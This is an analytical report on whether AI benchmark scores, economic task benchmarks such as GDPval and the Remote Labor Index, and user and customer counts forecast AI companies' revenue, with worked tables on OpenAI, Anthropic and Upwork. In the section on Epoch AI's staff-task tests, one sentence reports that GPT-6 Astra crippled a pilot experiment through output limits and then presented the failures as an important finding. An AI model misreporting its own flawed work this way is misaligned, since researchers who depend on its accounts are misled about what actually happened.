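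This sequence doesn't show that scores are irrelevant to revenue. Companies may sign contracts months after a model's release, a shortage of computing power can cap sales, and Anthropic's lead in June was smaller than the margin of error. Three quarters would also be too few to show a relationship, even if the index leader had been the faster-growing lab in all of them. If the two were unrelated and coincided half the time, they would still match in all three quarters one time in eight. It would take five matches in a row to bring that chance below one in twenty, and that assumes the quarters are independent, which they aren't in a business built on subscriptions and long contracts.

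### When the average misleads a buyer

Some of the gap between scores and spending may arise because customers use models for different things. Gans's model of uneven ability makes the resulting error predictable. With two task types, it depends on two differences:

error rate in use − error rate on the benchmark = (*q* − *b*) × (*e*ᵤ − *e*ᵣ)

Here *q* is the share of unusual tasks in the organisation's work, *b* is their share on the benchmark, and *e*ᵤ and *e*ᵣ are the model's error rates on unusual and routine tasks. The benchmark is accurate if *q* equals *b* or if the two error rates are equal.

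The mismatch can also reverse the ranking of two models. In this made-up example, half of the benchmark's queries are routine and half are unusual, while four in five of an office's queries are unusual.

| | Correct on routine queries | Correct on unusual queries | Benchmark score | Correct in the office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 85% | 92% | 87.8% |
| Model B | 93% | 89% | 91% | 89.8% |

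The office should choose model B, even though model A leads the benchmark by a point, because at 10,000 queries a month B makes 1,020 mistakes and A makes 1,220. A is the better choice only for organisations where fewer than 60% of queries are unusual.

Equal gains in benchmark score can also differ greatly in value. If the developer of model A makes it one percentage point more accurate on routine queries, the benchmark score rises by half a point and the office's accuracy by 0.2 points. The same improvement on unusual queries also raises the score by half a point, but it raises the office's accuracy by 0.8 points. A revenue forecast based on the benchmark score would be the same in both cases.

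Gans argues that providers should publish results by type of task, so that organisations can apply their own weights, and that organisations should consider auditing their task mix before committing to a system. Gans's model also bears on where to spend money on reliability and when staff should check the output. A detailed audit may show that a small improvement on one type of task is worth more than a new AI model with a higher average score.

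The model is a theoretical argument, but some evidence shows that ability is uneven enough to matter. For example, Hong found a 17-point gap between the two index leaders on Epoch AI's own work. Zhu compared the general capability score with models' answers to individual questions on five benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.73, but only 0.10 for chess puzzles.

In a forecast of the whole industry's revenue, the errors might partly cancel, because the benchmark is too optimistic for some organisations and too pessimistic for others. They won't cancel if spending is concentrated in a few uses, and programming's large share of OpenRouter's traffic suggests that it is, at least among customers who build software. A general index that weighted coding and physics problems equally could then move for months without affecting sales.

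### The six tests applied to general scores

A general benchmark score predicts a model's other scores better than its release date does, and it helps explain which model versions gain customers on one marketplace. We don't yet know whether it improves forecasts of a company's revenue, because none of these studies compares a forecast that uses the score with one based on past revenue.

| Test | Evidence on general benchmark scores | Result |
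|---|---|---|
| 1. Improves on past revenue | No direct test, and the 2025 and 2026 index leaders were not consistently the labs gaining revenue fastest | Unproven |
| 2. Works on new data | Zhang and colleagues' formula matched average declines in market share on new data, though age alone might do as well | Pass for market share, unproven for revenue |
| 3. Close to payment | A test score requires no customer | Fail |
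| 4. Stable and checkable | Independent groups publish their methods, but dropping six benchmarks cut the estimated price premium sharply | Mixed |
| 5. Keeps its meaning under reward | Six of nine linking benchmarks gave results consistent with training on the questions | Doubtful |
| 6. Survives changed conditions | The price premium for capability shrank between early 2025 and mid-2026, and closed models lost most of their share of OpenRouter's traffic while the gap in scores stayed about the same | Fail |

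## Are benchmarks built from paid work better predictors?

Scores on tasks such as writing legal memos, preparing sales quotes or animating products should be more closely related to economic value than scores on exam questions, though Zhu's factor analysis gives some reason for doubt because it found no separate economic factor. Scores also differ widely between economic benchmarks. In February 2026, the best AI systems scored 74% on one and 4% on another.

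### Tasks and graders

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) covers the widest range of occupations. It includes the 44 largely digital occupations with the biggest total wage bills in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Workers in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. One task, for example, is to prepare a price quote in a spreadsheet as an account manager at a medical equipment maker. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

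Other experts in the same occupation grade the results by ranking unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. The usual score is the share of comparisons in which they prefer the model's work or call it a tie. Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results with 47.6%. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026). With that share of ties, two equally good workers would each score 57%, so the graders clearly preferred the model's work.

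The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI on jobs that clients had commissioned from freelancers. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, bought most of its 240 projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, along with the client's brief and files. The projects include product animations, architectural drawings, music arrangements and video advertisements. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost the client $200, but a few large projects raise the averages to 29 hours and about $600. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work passes.

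RLI's evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but agreement would be high even by chance because almost every project failed. The best system at launch passed only 2.5% of projects, and two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% would agree about 95% of the time. We therefore can't tell from the 94% figure whether RLI's evaluators would pick the same few successes. GDPval's experts agreed less often, 71% of the time, but on work where the verdict was much less predictable.

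APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Each takes an expert about two hours. In one, the model must decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European privacy law. The model must find the relevant documents in a file system that also contains unrelated clients' papers, and an AI judge checks its answer against a list of facts. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score, 30%, in February 2026. Mercor used language models to make the tasks harder during review, so a score of 30% may understate how much ordinary banking or legal work the model could do.

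METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports a length of time instead of a percentage. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, for which it also knows or estimates how long a skilled person needs. It then fits a curve on which a model's success rate falls as the human time rises:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If *h* is four hours and *β* is 1, the model should complete 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The horizon is measured in human hours, and the model may finish in minutes.

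### Why one score was 74% and the other 4%

GDPval and RLI both compare AI work with a professional's, so the scoring rule explains little of the gap. Brand and Burnham point to two differences in the work. RLI projects take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks, and they require images, sound and 3D models, which AI handles worse than text.

Later results count against project length as a cause of failure. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* grouped RLI projects by how long they had taken the freelancer. The models' success rate was flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Transcribing a piece of music is quick for a professional but beyond current models, while models can make some digital art in minutes that takes a person hours. A time horizon makes no sense on such data, because success doesn't drop through 50% at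 any length. METR's measure may describe software work well, but we can't assume that a horizon measured there applies to design or music.

The type of output is therefore the more likely explanation. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, and usually produce a text or an Office file. Mazeika and colleagues wanted to cover design, audio and video, and they left out some work that models do well, such as back-end programming, which was hard to inspect in the evaluators' web viewer.

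The agents' tools also affected their scores. The agents worked on Linux, which does not run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so they had to use weaker substitutes. In the first tests, they also had only an hour per project and little relevant software. But Claude Opus 4.5 was tested with better tools and still scored only about 4%.

### RLI since February

| Best published result at the time, or tested in July 2026 | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
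|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (July 2026) | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (July 2026) | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% | 38 |

The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives Fable 5's rate as 16.1%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) attributes the difference to American export controls, which interrupted the test after 218 projects. The 16.1% covers only those projects. Even if Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%, still far ahead of the others.

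Some of the rise since February comes from a better test setup. In July each agent had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs, which it could operate by taking screenshots and clicking. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. The three models tested in July shared most of these advantages, so the differences among them are better evidence about capability than the rise since February. That comparison is still imperfect because Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the others had $50.

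The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge on four earlier systems until its verdicts matched the human pass rate of about 3%. On the two newer models that it had not seen, the judge passed two to three times as many projects as people did:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

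In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge that never opens the 3D file will miss this. The AI judge still ranked the models almost correctly (rank correlation 0.90), so AI grading is more reliable for comparing models than for estimating how much work they can do.

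Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, in which Gemini 3 Pro compares the work of different models. This ranks the models but doesn't measure their success rate against humans, so it can't update GPT-5.2 Pro's 74%. That score is now ten months old, and several stronger models have come out since.

RLI's July figures are probably out of date as well, because models have improved at operating software, one of their main weaknesses on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, at about 40 minutes per task. The company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

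### What the tasks leave out

In all three benchmarks that Brand and Burnham reviewed (GDPval, RLI and APEX-Agents), the model receives one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result. An employee or a freelancer would ask what the client wanted, show a draft and revise it. GDPval and RLI also supply exactly the files the task needs, though this is more realistic for freelance jobs than for office work. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files, but none of the three includes the company policies, history and strategy that a worker has to bear in mind.

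When OpenAI's team gave models less of the context that a GDPval task normally supplies, the models did worse. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or talking to other people. Such tasks make up much of a manager's or salesperson's work.

GDPval has a smaller flaw that grows with time. More than half of its tasks involve research on the live web, and about 5% are set on a date that has now passed. One calls for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model tested later can look up what happened, so its score may improve without any gain in ability.

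Brand and Burnham conclude that a model could saturate these benchmarks without replacing the professions they cover. They expect people to spend more time delegating and checking, as programmers already do, and expect scores to rise along with usefulness. That expectation is reasonable, but it is based on their judgement of the tasks, and they did not test it on economic data.

These benchmarks also cover only some kinds of paid work. GDPval includes 44 occupations from a list of 831, and RLI includes 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Kan and colleagues argue that GDPval should not have chosen its fields by share of GDP, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their GDPx leaves out government and real estate and concentrates on fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading.

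The best way to weight a benchmark's tasks depends on the kind of value being forecast. A forecast of national output needs weights based on the size of each sector, while a forecast of AI companies' revenue needs weights based on spending on AI. Programming, for example, makes up a far larger share of OpenRouter's traffic than of the economy. But a benchmark limited to fields where AI already sells well could miss the next field where people start buying it.

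### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to avoid some of these gaps by testing models on jobs its own staff do. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, researcher Anson Ho describes the first test, in which he gave AI agents tasks he did regularly. The agents failed every task. By October 2026 the tests covered 11 tasks and six models, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and the models had to gather context and use tools as employees do.

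Graders scored each result against the requirements they would apply to an employee's work. Only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand over the task. The two top models averaged 65%, but Hong and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean they are two thirds of the way to automating the work, since they may have met mainly the easier requirements. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited output length so severely that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

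Scores on staff tasks and on Epoch AI's index moved differently between October and November:

| Round | Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Average on staff tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 174 | 65% |

If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's model gained about five index points but did no better on staff tasks, while Anthropic's gained eight index points and 17 percentage points on staff tasks. A one-point gain on the index would then not correspond to a fixed gain in useful work, even over a single month. But there were so few tasks that a couple of unusual results could account for much of the difference.

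No model met the employee standard on any task in November, though Hong found that two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level expected of a contractor. The test's design also holds the pass rate down. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task in October because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks once a model can do them, the pass rate could stay at zero while its staff hand more and more work to models.

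The threshold also makes average scores hard to convert into value. A model that averages 82% over ten tasks might score 82% on each, in which case a person has to correct all ten. Or it might score 100% on four and 70% on the other six, in which case the firm can automate four.

### Putting a price on a task

GDPval attaches a dollar value to each task by multiplying the time an expert needs by the median hourly wage in that occupation:

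value of task = expert hours × median hourly wage

A seven-hour task in an occupation with a median wage of $50 an hour is valued at $350, an estimate of what the human work costs. The estimate doesn't measure what a customer paid for the AI's version, which may never have been sold.

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to GDPval's 220 published tasks. It credited a model with a task's full value if an AI judge rated the model's work at least as good as the expert's, and with nothing otherwise. GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was credited with an average of $74.19 per task and cost about $1.92 per task to run. A seller charging twice the running cost would receive $3.84, or about a twentieth of the credited value. Most of the rest would go to the buyer if they would otherwise have hired the expert and didn't need to spend time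 checking the result.

Occupations also rank differently by success rate than by dollar value, which an average success rate doesn't show. GLM 5.2 succeeded most often in concierge and recreation work, such as planning trips, but created the most net value per task in engineering, where an hour of expert time costs more.

In a second comparison, Zeinali and colleagues measured GLM 5.2 against experts who had AI help. These experts needed about 23% less time than unaided experts, so each success by the model replaced fewer hours, and the model matched their work about half as often. Net value per task fell by 70%, from about $72 to about $22. Energy use stayed the same, so net value per unit of energy also fell by 70%. As more professionals adopt AI, the comparison with unaided experts will therefore overstate what automation adds.

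RLI's values come from prices that clients paid, which are better evidence than an hourly wage but are still prices for human work. They also show that the price of work is only loosely related to the hours it takes. RLI projects cost around $21 per hour of work on average, while Brand and Burnham note that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than a typical 29-hour RLI project.

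Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure called autoflation, which is how much the total cost of the 240 projects would fall if clients used whichever was cheaper for each one, the freelancer or an AI system that had completed it successfully. The calculation leaves out the cost of failed attempts. For example, if ten projects cost $600 each and an agent tried each for $50 but succeeded on only two, the calculation would show a saving of $1,100 and omit the $400 spent on the eight failures.

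| How the client proceeds | Total cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Hires freelancers for all ten | $6,000 | – |
| Uses the agent only on the two it can do (autoflation) | $4,900 | 18% |
| Tries the agent on all ten, then hires for the eight failures | $5,300 | 12% |
| The same, with $40 of checking per attempt | $5,700 | 5% |

The client saves 18% only if it knows in advance which projects the agent will complete. The cost of failed attempts could matter more for Fable 5. If it had spent the full $150 budgeted for each project, each of its 38 successes would have cost about $950, compared with an average human price of about $600. Its actual spending was lower because the Center for AI Safety set the budget so that most attempts would finish within it.

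### Have the scores forecast any spending?

None of the benchmark studies compares its scores with later hiring, freelance spending or revenue. The closest evidence comes from Upwork, the marketplace that supplied most of RLI's projects.

Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, tracked 49,610 Upwork freelancers and about 2.3 million contracts from 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, job history and ratings also became less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rate became more useful. Siddiq and Zhang grouped categories by exposure to AI, so their study shows that demand responded to AI, but not whether a benchmark score would have predicted the size of the response.

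*扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, cites larger falls from the data firm Vollna. Vollna counted more than 2.2 million Upwork postings in 2025, with falls of 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation. In early 2026 Upwork told investors that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less.

These falls don't fit RLI's results well. At least half of its projects cost $200 or less, the price range where the falls occurred on Upwork, yet the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. RLI has little writing or translation, which may explain part of the mismatch, and its pass mark may explain more. An evaluator rejects AI work that falls short of the freelancer's, but a client with a $100 budget may prefer a slightly worse logo that costs nothing. People can also use AI to do most of a job themselves and never post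 it. The automation rate could therefore stay near zero while freelancers lost orders.

GDPval seems to fit better, since models did well on its writing tasks and postings for writing work fell furthest. But with only a handful of categories, such a match is easy to find afterwards. Upwork postings also fell 19.1% overall in the first half of 2026, and entry-level postings fell 29.3%, so a forecaster would first have to separate AI's effect from a general decline.

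It isn't even clear whether a higher score should raise or lower spending. The same article reports that the number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year while average income per contract fell by 13%, which implies that total spending in that category grew by about 65%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Better models may reduce spending on simple jobs and increase it on complex ones, and a useful forecast would have to predict the two effects separately.

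Upwork is in the best position to run the missing test because it has both benchmark scores and data on client spending. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You*, the company built a benchmark from 322 jobs that freelancers had completed and clients had accepted. Expert freelancers wrote between five and 20 acceptance criteria for each job. Upwork could check whether agents' scores in each job category predict changes in client spending the following year, and whether the scores improve on a forecast from the category's past spending trend.

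Outsiders would struggle to do this with the existing benchmarks. RLI has about ten projects per category, and even Fable 5 passed fewer than two per category on average. GDPval has 30 tasks per occupation. If a model scores 74% in an occupation, the margin of error is about 16 points either way, and it would be nearly 40 with only the five published tasks per occupation. Both benchmarks are also new, so only a few record scores can be compared with several years of revenue.

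### The six tests applied to economic benchmarks

The benchmarks differ most on the fifth test, whether scores keep their meaning once developers are rewarded for raising them. RLI keeps 230 of its 240 projects private, so developers can't easily train on them. GDPval's prompts and reference files for 220 tasks are public. OpenAI also sells some of the models that GDPval grades, although a competitor's model led the first results. Small changes to a prompt can also raise a score. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points when OpenAI's team told it to check its formatting and inspect its files as images. A customer would value tidier documents, but the gain came from better instructions to the same model.

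| Test | Evidence on economic benchmarks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Improves on past revenue | No study compares the scores with a forecast from past spending or revenue | Unproven |
| 2. Works on new data | No one has used the scores to forecast later spending, and RLI's record has few points | Unproven |
| 3. Close to payment | RLI uses jobs that clients paid for, but the money went to people, and GDPval's dollar values are estimated wage costs | Partial pass |
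| 4. Stable and checkable | Researchers publish their methods, but RLI's setup changed between rounds, and Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* rates that benchmark as lacking enough information for a verdict | Mixed |
| 5. Keeps its meaning under reward | RLI keeps most projects private, while GDPval's published tasks are open to training | Better for RLI than for GDPval |
| 6. Survives changed conditions | GLM 5.2's net value on GDPval tasks fell by 70% when the experts it competed with also used AI | Fail for dollar values, unproven for scores |

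## Do user and customer counts track AI revenue?

User counts come later than benchmark scores in the chain from capability to profit because they measure how many people use a product. Customer counts come later still because they measure how many pay for it.

### Free users

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion total weekly users. Alphabet counted one billion monthly users for the Gemini app, up from 650 million a year earlier.

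A weekly count includes everyone who used a product at least once in seven days, while a monthly count covers a period about four times as long. If 600 million people use an app every week and another 400 million use it once a month, the monthly count is one billion. Only about a quarter of the occasional users appear in any given week, so the weekly count is about 700 million. Gemini's monthly figure could therefore be well below a billion if users were counted weekly, as OpenAI counts them.

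Headline user and customer counts combine people who pay with people who don't. In February 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users and 50 million consumer subscribers, so about one user in 18 paid for a subscription.

The nearest equivalent for Anthropic is its customer count. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private research firm Sacra, puts this at about 40 million customers in the year to September 2026, nearly all of them small.

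| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| People or firms counted | 1.2 billion weekly users, mostly free | About 40 million customers |
| Run-rate revenue | $50 billion (end of November) | $81 billion (end of October) |
| Run-rate revenue per head | $42 a year | About $2,000 a year |
| Growth in run rate since the end of 2025 | 2.4 times | 9 times |

OpenAI had by far the larger audience, but Anthropic had more revenue and faster growth, so ranking the two companies by audience size would have put them in the wrong order. The per-user revenue figures are rough because both companies' revenue includes sales to businesses and because they calculate run rates differently.

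Growth in user numbers accounts for a little under half of OpenAI's revenue growth between late 2025 and September 2026. You and Bye put the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about the industry, quotes Anthropic's figure of about $9 billion for the end of 2025, which leaves about $21 billion for OpenAI. ChatGPT had just over 800 million weekly users in autumn 2025, so OpenAI earned about $26 a year from each. By September 2026 it had 1.5 times as many users and earned about 1.6 times as much from each.

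User counts did not predict the stall in OpenAI's revenue. Revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters, according to Landymore, and the company published its highest user count at the end of September. Revenue then stayed flat for two months, which insiders attributed to customers not increasing their spending. A large user base doesn't guarantee a profit either. OpenAI's operating loss last quarter was $13.5 billion, or about $11 per weekly user, roughly equal to its revenue per user in the same period.

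Advertising could make free users more valuable. OpenAI has begun showing adverts to people on its free and cheapest plans, and a spokesman said this business was growing rapidly. If advertising becomes a large part of OpenAI's revenue, user counts will matter more to the company.

### Character.AI

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented AI characters, had many users but little revenue. In October 2025 its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told CNBC that it had about 20 million monthly users and would end the year with annualised revenue of $50 million, or about $2.50 a year per monthly user.

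The company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, which still needs court approval. If the platform still had about 20 million monthly users, the bid was about $1.60 per user. Excite paid about $85 per monthly visitor for Bluemountainarts in 1999.

The company had other problems besides low revenue. Families had sued it over the deaths of users who were minors, and in late 2025 it stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended chats, which probably drove away some of its most enthusiastic users. Objections from 42 state attorneys general to a sale of users' chats may also have lowered the sale price. But because the service earned only $2.50 per user, the company had little money to pay for lawsuits or to survive losing part of its audience.

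### Large customers

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before listing its shares, was the first detailed public account of who pays a leading AI developer. The company amended it twice in the following weeks. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives the customer numbers for the twelve months to 30 September:

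| Revenue from the customer over twelve months | Number of customers |
|---|---|
| At least $100,000 | More than 11,900 |
| At least $1 million | More than 1,900 |
| At least $10 million | About 250 |

Sacra reports that the 11,900 customers in the top row brought in $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. That share is consistent with the quarterly accounts, which total $35.3 billion for the year. The top-row customers paid an average of about $2.2 million each, and the other 40 million paid about $230 each, close to the price of a basic subscription. At each group's average spending, 10% more large customers (about 1,200) would add 7.4% to Anthropic's revenue, while 10% more small customers (four million) would add 2.6%.

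At Anthropic, the number of large customers has tracked revenue closely. It grew 12.5-fold in a year, from just over 950 to 11,900 (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*), while quarterly revenue grew 12.3-fold.

The number of customers spending more than $100,000 a year tracks revenue partly because it depends on spending. Suppose four customers spend $20,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $120,000 a year, and each then triples its spending. The number above $100,000 rises from one to three, although the seller has no new customers. The count therefore grows much as revenue does, and it is published at the same time, so it gives investors no advance notice of revenue growth.

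Anthropic has also changed its definition of a large customer. In its September 2025 funding announcement, Anthropic (2025) counted accounts with more than $100,000 in run-rate revenue, while the prospectus uses revenue received over twelve months. A firm that signed up two months ago and spends $10,000 a month is a large customer under the old definition but not the new one. The old count had grown nearly sevenfold in a year, but that growth can't be combined with the 12.5-fold rise in the new count.

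*The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about $1.7 billion each. If a customer of that average size halved its spending, revenue would fall by about 2.5%. The five largest customers' share seems to be falling. Sacra's figures put it at 21% in the third quarter, which implies nearly 30% in the first half, assuming they were the same five.

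How Anthropic sells its products and records the sales also affects how much its revenue is worth. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic records the full amount that these customers pay, including the cloud company's share, and lists that share as a sales expense. A rival that recorded only its own share would report less revenue for the same sale. Internet companies similarly grossed up their revenue in 1999.

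Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policies or terms of service. The company would lose this revenue if it fully enforced its rules. Some outside experts told Fried that much of it comes from distillation, in which a developer queries a model on a huge scale to train its own.

### Run rate against recognised revenue

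Recognised revenue is what a company records in its accounts for a period that has ended. Anthropic calculates its run rate from more recent sales:

run rate = 13 × usage fees over the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription fees

On 31 October the result was about $81 billion. Recognised revenue for the third quarter was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion when multiplied by four. Most of the difference arises because sales were still growing, so October's sales were higher than the third quarter's monthly average.

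Usage fees make the run rate volatile. If one customer spends an extra $100 million on a single project in the 28 days used to calculate it, the run rate rises by $1.3 billion, but the year's revenue rises by only $100 million. Anthropic cautions that the figure can swing with holiday usage. It also says the figure is not a forecast and nobody outside the company has verified the data behind it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The formula itself seems stable, since it matches a Reuters Breakingviews description that Willison quoted in May.

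Even so, analysts could have used it to forecast. The table compares two simple forecasts of Anthropic's quarterly revenue, in billions of dollars. The trend forecast assumes that revenue will grow as fast as it did in the previous quarter, and the other divides a run rate from early in the quarter by four.

| Quarter of 2026 | Trend forecast | Run-rate forecast | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
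| Second | 11.0 | 7.5 | 11.6 |
| Third | 28.2 | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| Fourth | 24.9 | 17.8 | Not yet reported |

The trend forecast was better for the second quarter, when growth stayed fast, and far worse for the third, when growth slowed. The run rate reflected the slowdown because it already included some of the quarter's sales. But a forecast based on the run rate leaves out further growth, so it is too low whenever a company is expanding. It will probably be too low for the fourth quarter, because the run rate had already risen from $71 billion to $81 billion by the end of October. Two quarters are too few to show which method is better, and the July run rate is Sacra's estimate.

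October's 14% rise would compound to about 48% over a quarter, close to the third quarter's growth of 47%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's reading of the prospectus, expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter after a summer in which customers were unhappy with several Claude models and impressed by OpenAI's Astra. October's figure suggests that growth has instead held steady.

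### Why retention of 900% is unlikely to last

Net revenue retention compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same customers spent a year earlier. Anthropic reported about 900% at the end of September, meaning that these customers were spending about $9 for every $1 they had spent a year before. Outside estimates had been much lower. In June, the data company PitchBook (2026) put the figure at a conservative 140% and at most 170%.

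Retention can't exceed revenue growth, because total revenue includes spending by both existing and new customers. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew 12.3-fold in the year to September. If the ninefold retention figure covers the same customers and period, existing customers account for nearly three quarters of current revenue.

If revenue grows by 47% in each of the next four quarters, which would still be very fast, it will be 4.6 times as high by September 2027. Retention could then not exceed about 460%, even if Anthropic won no new customers. If revenue grew by 20% a quarter, the limit would be about 207%. Retention will therefore probably halve within a year, even if no customer becomes less satisfied. Anthropic warns that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply.

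Customers' budgets also limit growth. About half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. Fried reports that those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. A company that started at 0.1% and increased its spending ninefold each year would reach 0.9% after one year, 8.1% after two and 73% after three. The low starting share leaves room for growth, but it also explains why early growth rates are so high. A firm can easily multiply its bill by nine when it extends a tool from one team to the whole company, but it can make that expansion only once.

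Revenue retention can also be high when most customers have left. Suppose ten customers each spend $100,000. Six leave, three keep spending the same amount, and the tenth raises its spending to $8.7 million. The group's spending has risen from $1 million to $9 million, so retention is 900%. The formula for valuing a customer base doesn't work with a figure like this, because it assumes steady retention and gives a negative value when the rate is 900%.

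Subscribers usually pay until they cancel, but most of Anthropic's revenue doesn't come from subscriptions. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that usage-based sales made up 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026, and that much of the revenue has no long-term customer commitment. Sacra puts Anthropic's contracted but unrecognised revenue, the closest thing it has to an order backlog, at $13.8 billion at the end of September, or about two months of sales at October's run rate. Payments due on computing contracts and leases over the following twelve months came to $70.7 billion, about five times as much.

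Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, shifted much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Companies have also complained about cost. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described a survey of nearly 1,000 companies, from which the consultancy Bain concluded that "the value didn't arrive" after they invested in AI. Anthropic's revenue still rose by 47% in the following quarter, so complaints about value were no better than user counts at forecasting revenue over a few months.

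### How many businesses use AI

Surveys of business adoption don't rely on one seller's records, but their results depend heavily on the question asked. Four widely quoted figures, all from the second half of 2025, range from 10% to 88%.

| Source | Who counts as an adopter | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, original question | A firm that used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks | About 10% |
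| US Census Bureau, revised question | A firm that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | More than 17% |
| Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards | An American business on its platform that pays for AI products | About 45% |
| McKinsey, a consultancy | An organisation that regularly uses AI in at least one function, according to the person surveyed | 88% |

The Census Bureau surveys a large sample of American firms every two weeks. When it widened its question about AI use in late 2025, the adoption rate rose by more than half, though firms can hardly have changed their behaviour that much between surveys. A restaurant owner who drafts job adverts with ChatGPT but doesn't use AI to produce meals would have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Anyone who joined the two series without noting the new wording would mistake the change for a boom in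 adoption.

Ramp's index is based on payments, so it doesn't depend on how people understand a survey question. But technology companies and fast-growing firms make up a larger share of Ramp's customers than of the economy as a whole, and the index misses staff who use free tools or pay from their own accounts. McKinsey's respondents are spread around the world and work mainly at larger organisations, where at least one department is likely to have tried AI.

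None of these rates weights firms by how much they spend. The United States has roughly six million firms with employees, so one percentage point of adoption in the Census survey represents about 60,000 firms. If each bought one $20 monthly subscription, together they would spend about $14 million a year, about as much as seven of Anthropic's large customers do.

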